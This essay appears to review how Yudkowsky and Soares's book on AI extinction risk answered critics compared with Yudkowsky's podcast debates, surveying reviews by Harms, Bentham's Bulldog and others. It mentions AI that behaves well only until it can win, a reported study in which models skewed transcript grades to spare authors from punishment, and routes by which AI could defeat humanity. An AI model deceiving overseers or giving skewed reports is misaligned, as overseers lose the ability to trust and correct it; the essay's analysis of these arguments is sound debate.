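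Applying Miessler's fourth step here would narrow the dispute. Both sides can accept that there would be a first such system, but they disagree about how much people would learn from the slightly weaker one before it. Those lessons should mostly carry over if a system with 99% of the necessary ability behaves like one with 100%, but they won't if an AI behaves well only until it can win. Hotz and Yudkowsky never reached that question in their spoken debate, but critics and defenders did in writing, so the slower format probably helped here.

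### What the defenders said

Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, answered another review by the philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog. The blogger thought the book was mostly well written and vivid, but complained that the authors had an annoying habit of giving metaphors instead of arguments. He accepted the evolution analogy as a way to build intuition, but said they mostly hadn't dealt with the differences between evolution and AI training.

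Harms replied that the authors do give simple arguments, and that they spend many words on the intuition because that helps uninformed readers most. He conceded that the main text doesn't go through all the differences. He described the book as a deliberately short introduction for the general public, and said that a non-expert who finished it as pessimistic as its authors would probably be making a mistake, because no single book on a wild and controversial topic should leave anyone so confident.

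This is a sensible standard, but it makes the book a weaker statement of the case than its title suggests. It also points to the audience, rather than the format, as a cause of the complaints. The podcasts and the book were both for people new to the subject, and Yudkowsky may use parables for that audience whether he is speaking or writing.

In *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, S.K. defended the book by summarising its argument chapter by chapter in a couple of paragraphs. S.K. called Yudkowsky's love of metaphors "an unfortunate quirk" that harms how people see his arguments but doesn't make them less relevant. The summary partly supports this, since it shows a sequence of claims beneath the stories. But it's short enough that the book could have included something like it.

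Other defenders rejected the demand for evidence. A commenter on the forum copy of the essay argued that some dangerous behaviour won't appear until AIs are very capable, so the case has to rest on logic. They said that if someone shows that a danger follows from how a future system will work, it's silly to reply that nobody has observed it yet. *Thoughts on likelihood of existential risks*, by a writer who is optimistic about alignment, similarly grants that unfalsifiable arguments with little evidence can still be right. These replies answer Barnett and colleagues better than they answer The Argument. The reviewer was exasperated by missing premises, and an argument that rests on logic has to state all its premises.

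### Readers the book helped

Some readers got a clear explanation from the book that the podcasts hadn't given them. *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, another semi-outsider review* is by someone who had read popular introductions to AI but had never found a simple, clear version of Yudkowsky's argument, and who "mostly got it" from the book. Another reader wasn't persuaded and thought the third part was bad, but still considered the first two parts the best available explanation of the risk for a general audience.

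Not every newcomer's guide agreed. *Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes looking forward to a detailed account of how modern AI works and why more advanced systems could be dangerous, and being disappointed. The two reviewers wanted different things. Parables can be enough to learn what Yudkowsky thinks, but readers need the technical explanation to judge whether he is right.

Bentham's Bulldog had criticised Yudkowsky before, but thought the book was better reasoned than some of Yudkowsky's earlier work. Reading it and watching Yudkowsky's interviews about it improved his opinion of him somewhat. He also drew on a podcast for one of the arguments he examined, about parents replacing their children's DNA.

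Other people dislike Yudkowsky's manner. A commenter on the forum copy of Barnett and colleagues' essay said that Yudkowsky routinely expresses contempt even for people on his side, and that it's nearly impossible to argue with him without getting angry. An interview makes such a trait more noticeable but doesn't cause it.

### How much the comparison can show

Book reviewers aren't representative of podcast listeners. Many of them write about AI for a living or had followed the argument for years, and they expect more from a book than from a conversation. If the book had fixed a problem for ordinary Bankless listeners, few of those listeners would have written a review to say so.

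Yudkowsky also had a co-author, Soares. The Argument credits Soares with about half the work of making Yudkowsky's style readable, and Bentham's Bulldog thought he was a good corrective to Yudkowsky's long-windedness. Any improvement may therefore be due to Soares rather than to the change from speech to print. The recurring faults are more significant because a second person had a chance to catch them, though Soares has defended the same position for years and may overlook the same gaps.

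The third difference is roughly two years of progress in AI. Yudkowsky had few real examples of misbehaving models in early 2023 and plenty by 2025, which should have made it easier to satisfy people who wanted evidence. But critics had also spent longer watching models behave well, and they wanted to know why the theory hadn't predicted it.

The evidence has kept changing since the book came out. When Changing Lanes reposted its review, the reviewer added a note about a recent Anthropic report in which researchers asked models to grade transcripts. The models gave positive judgements about 74% of the time when told that a negative one would get the transcript's author "punished", but only 3% of the time when told that a positive one would. The reviewer took this as a sign that AIs might be starting to want things. The sign is small, and wanting to spare someone is hardly an alien desire,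 but it concerns the premise the reviewer had found missing.

### Writing first, then talking

Harms and Bentham's Bulldog tried a mixture of the two formats. The blogger had put the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment from misaligned AI at 2.6%. He gave five ways in which things could turn out well, each with a probability that assumed the earlier ones had failed:

1. Nobody builds superintelligent agents (10%).
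2. Ordinary training makes them safe enough (70%).
3. Better alignment methods work (70%).
4. A near miss makes people shut the AIs down (60%).
5. The AIs turn out to be unable to defeat humanity (20%).

The chance that all five fail is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, or about 2.6%.

Harms objected that such lists can leave out other routes to disaster, and that people tend to give every stage a moderate probability. Someone could just as easily reach the opposite conclusion by giving humanity a 99% chance of surviving each of the next hundred years, which implies a 63% chance of doom. Hotz and Yudkowsky had the same dispute about chains of stages and alternative routes, so live debate didn't create that disagreement either.

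But Harms had a written list of the other side's claims, which Yudkowsky lacked with Hotz. He talked to the blogger privately, restated the five stages in his own words, and got him to agree that the restatement was accurate. He also asked what time limit the first stage had and learned that it had practically none. When he challenged the claim that existing AIs are nice and friendly, the blogger answered that they were not so much nice as not "agentic", meaning that they didn't do much on their own.

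By the end, Harms could say where he thought they disagreed most. The blogger believes models such as Claude are already aligned but future ones might not be. Harms believes no existing AI is aligned, and that current ones seem friendly because they are too weak to do much harm.

Harms still misunderstood one of the blogger's claims. The blogger had written that RLHF, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, might be enough to make AI safe, and Harms criticised that method at length. Another reader pointed out that the blogger had probably used the term loosely to mean ordinary alignment methods in general. Harms added a note to his essay admitting that much of the section might fail if the reader was right. Readers of the essay now see the correction beside the mistake, whereas viewers of the Hotz debate had to listen for Yudkowsky's corrections about foom while Hotz kept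 repeating the error.
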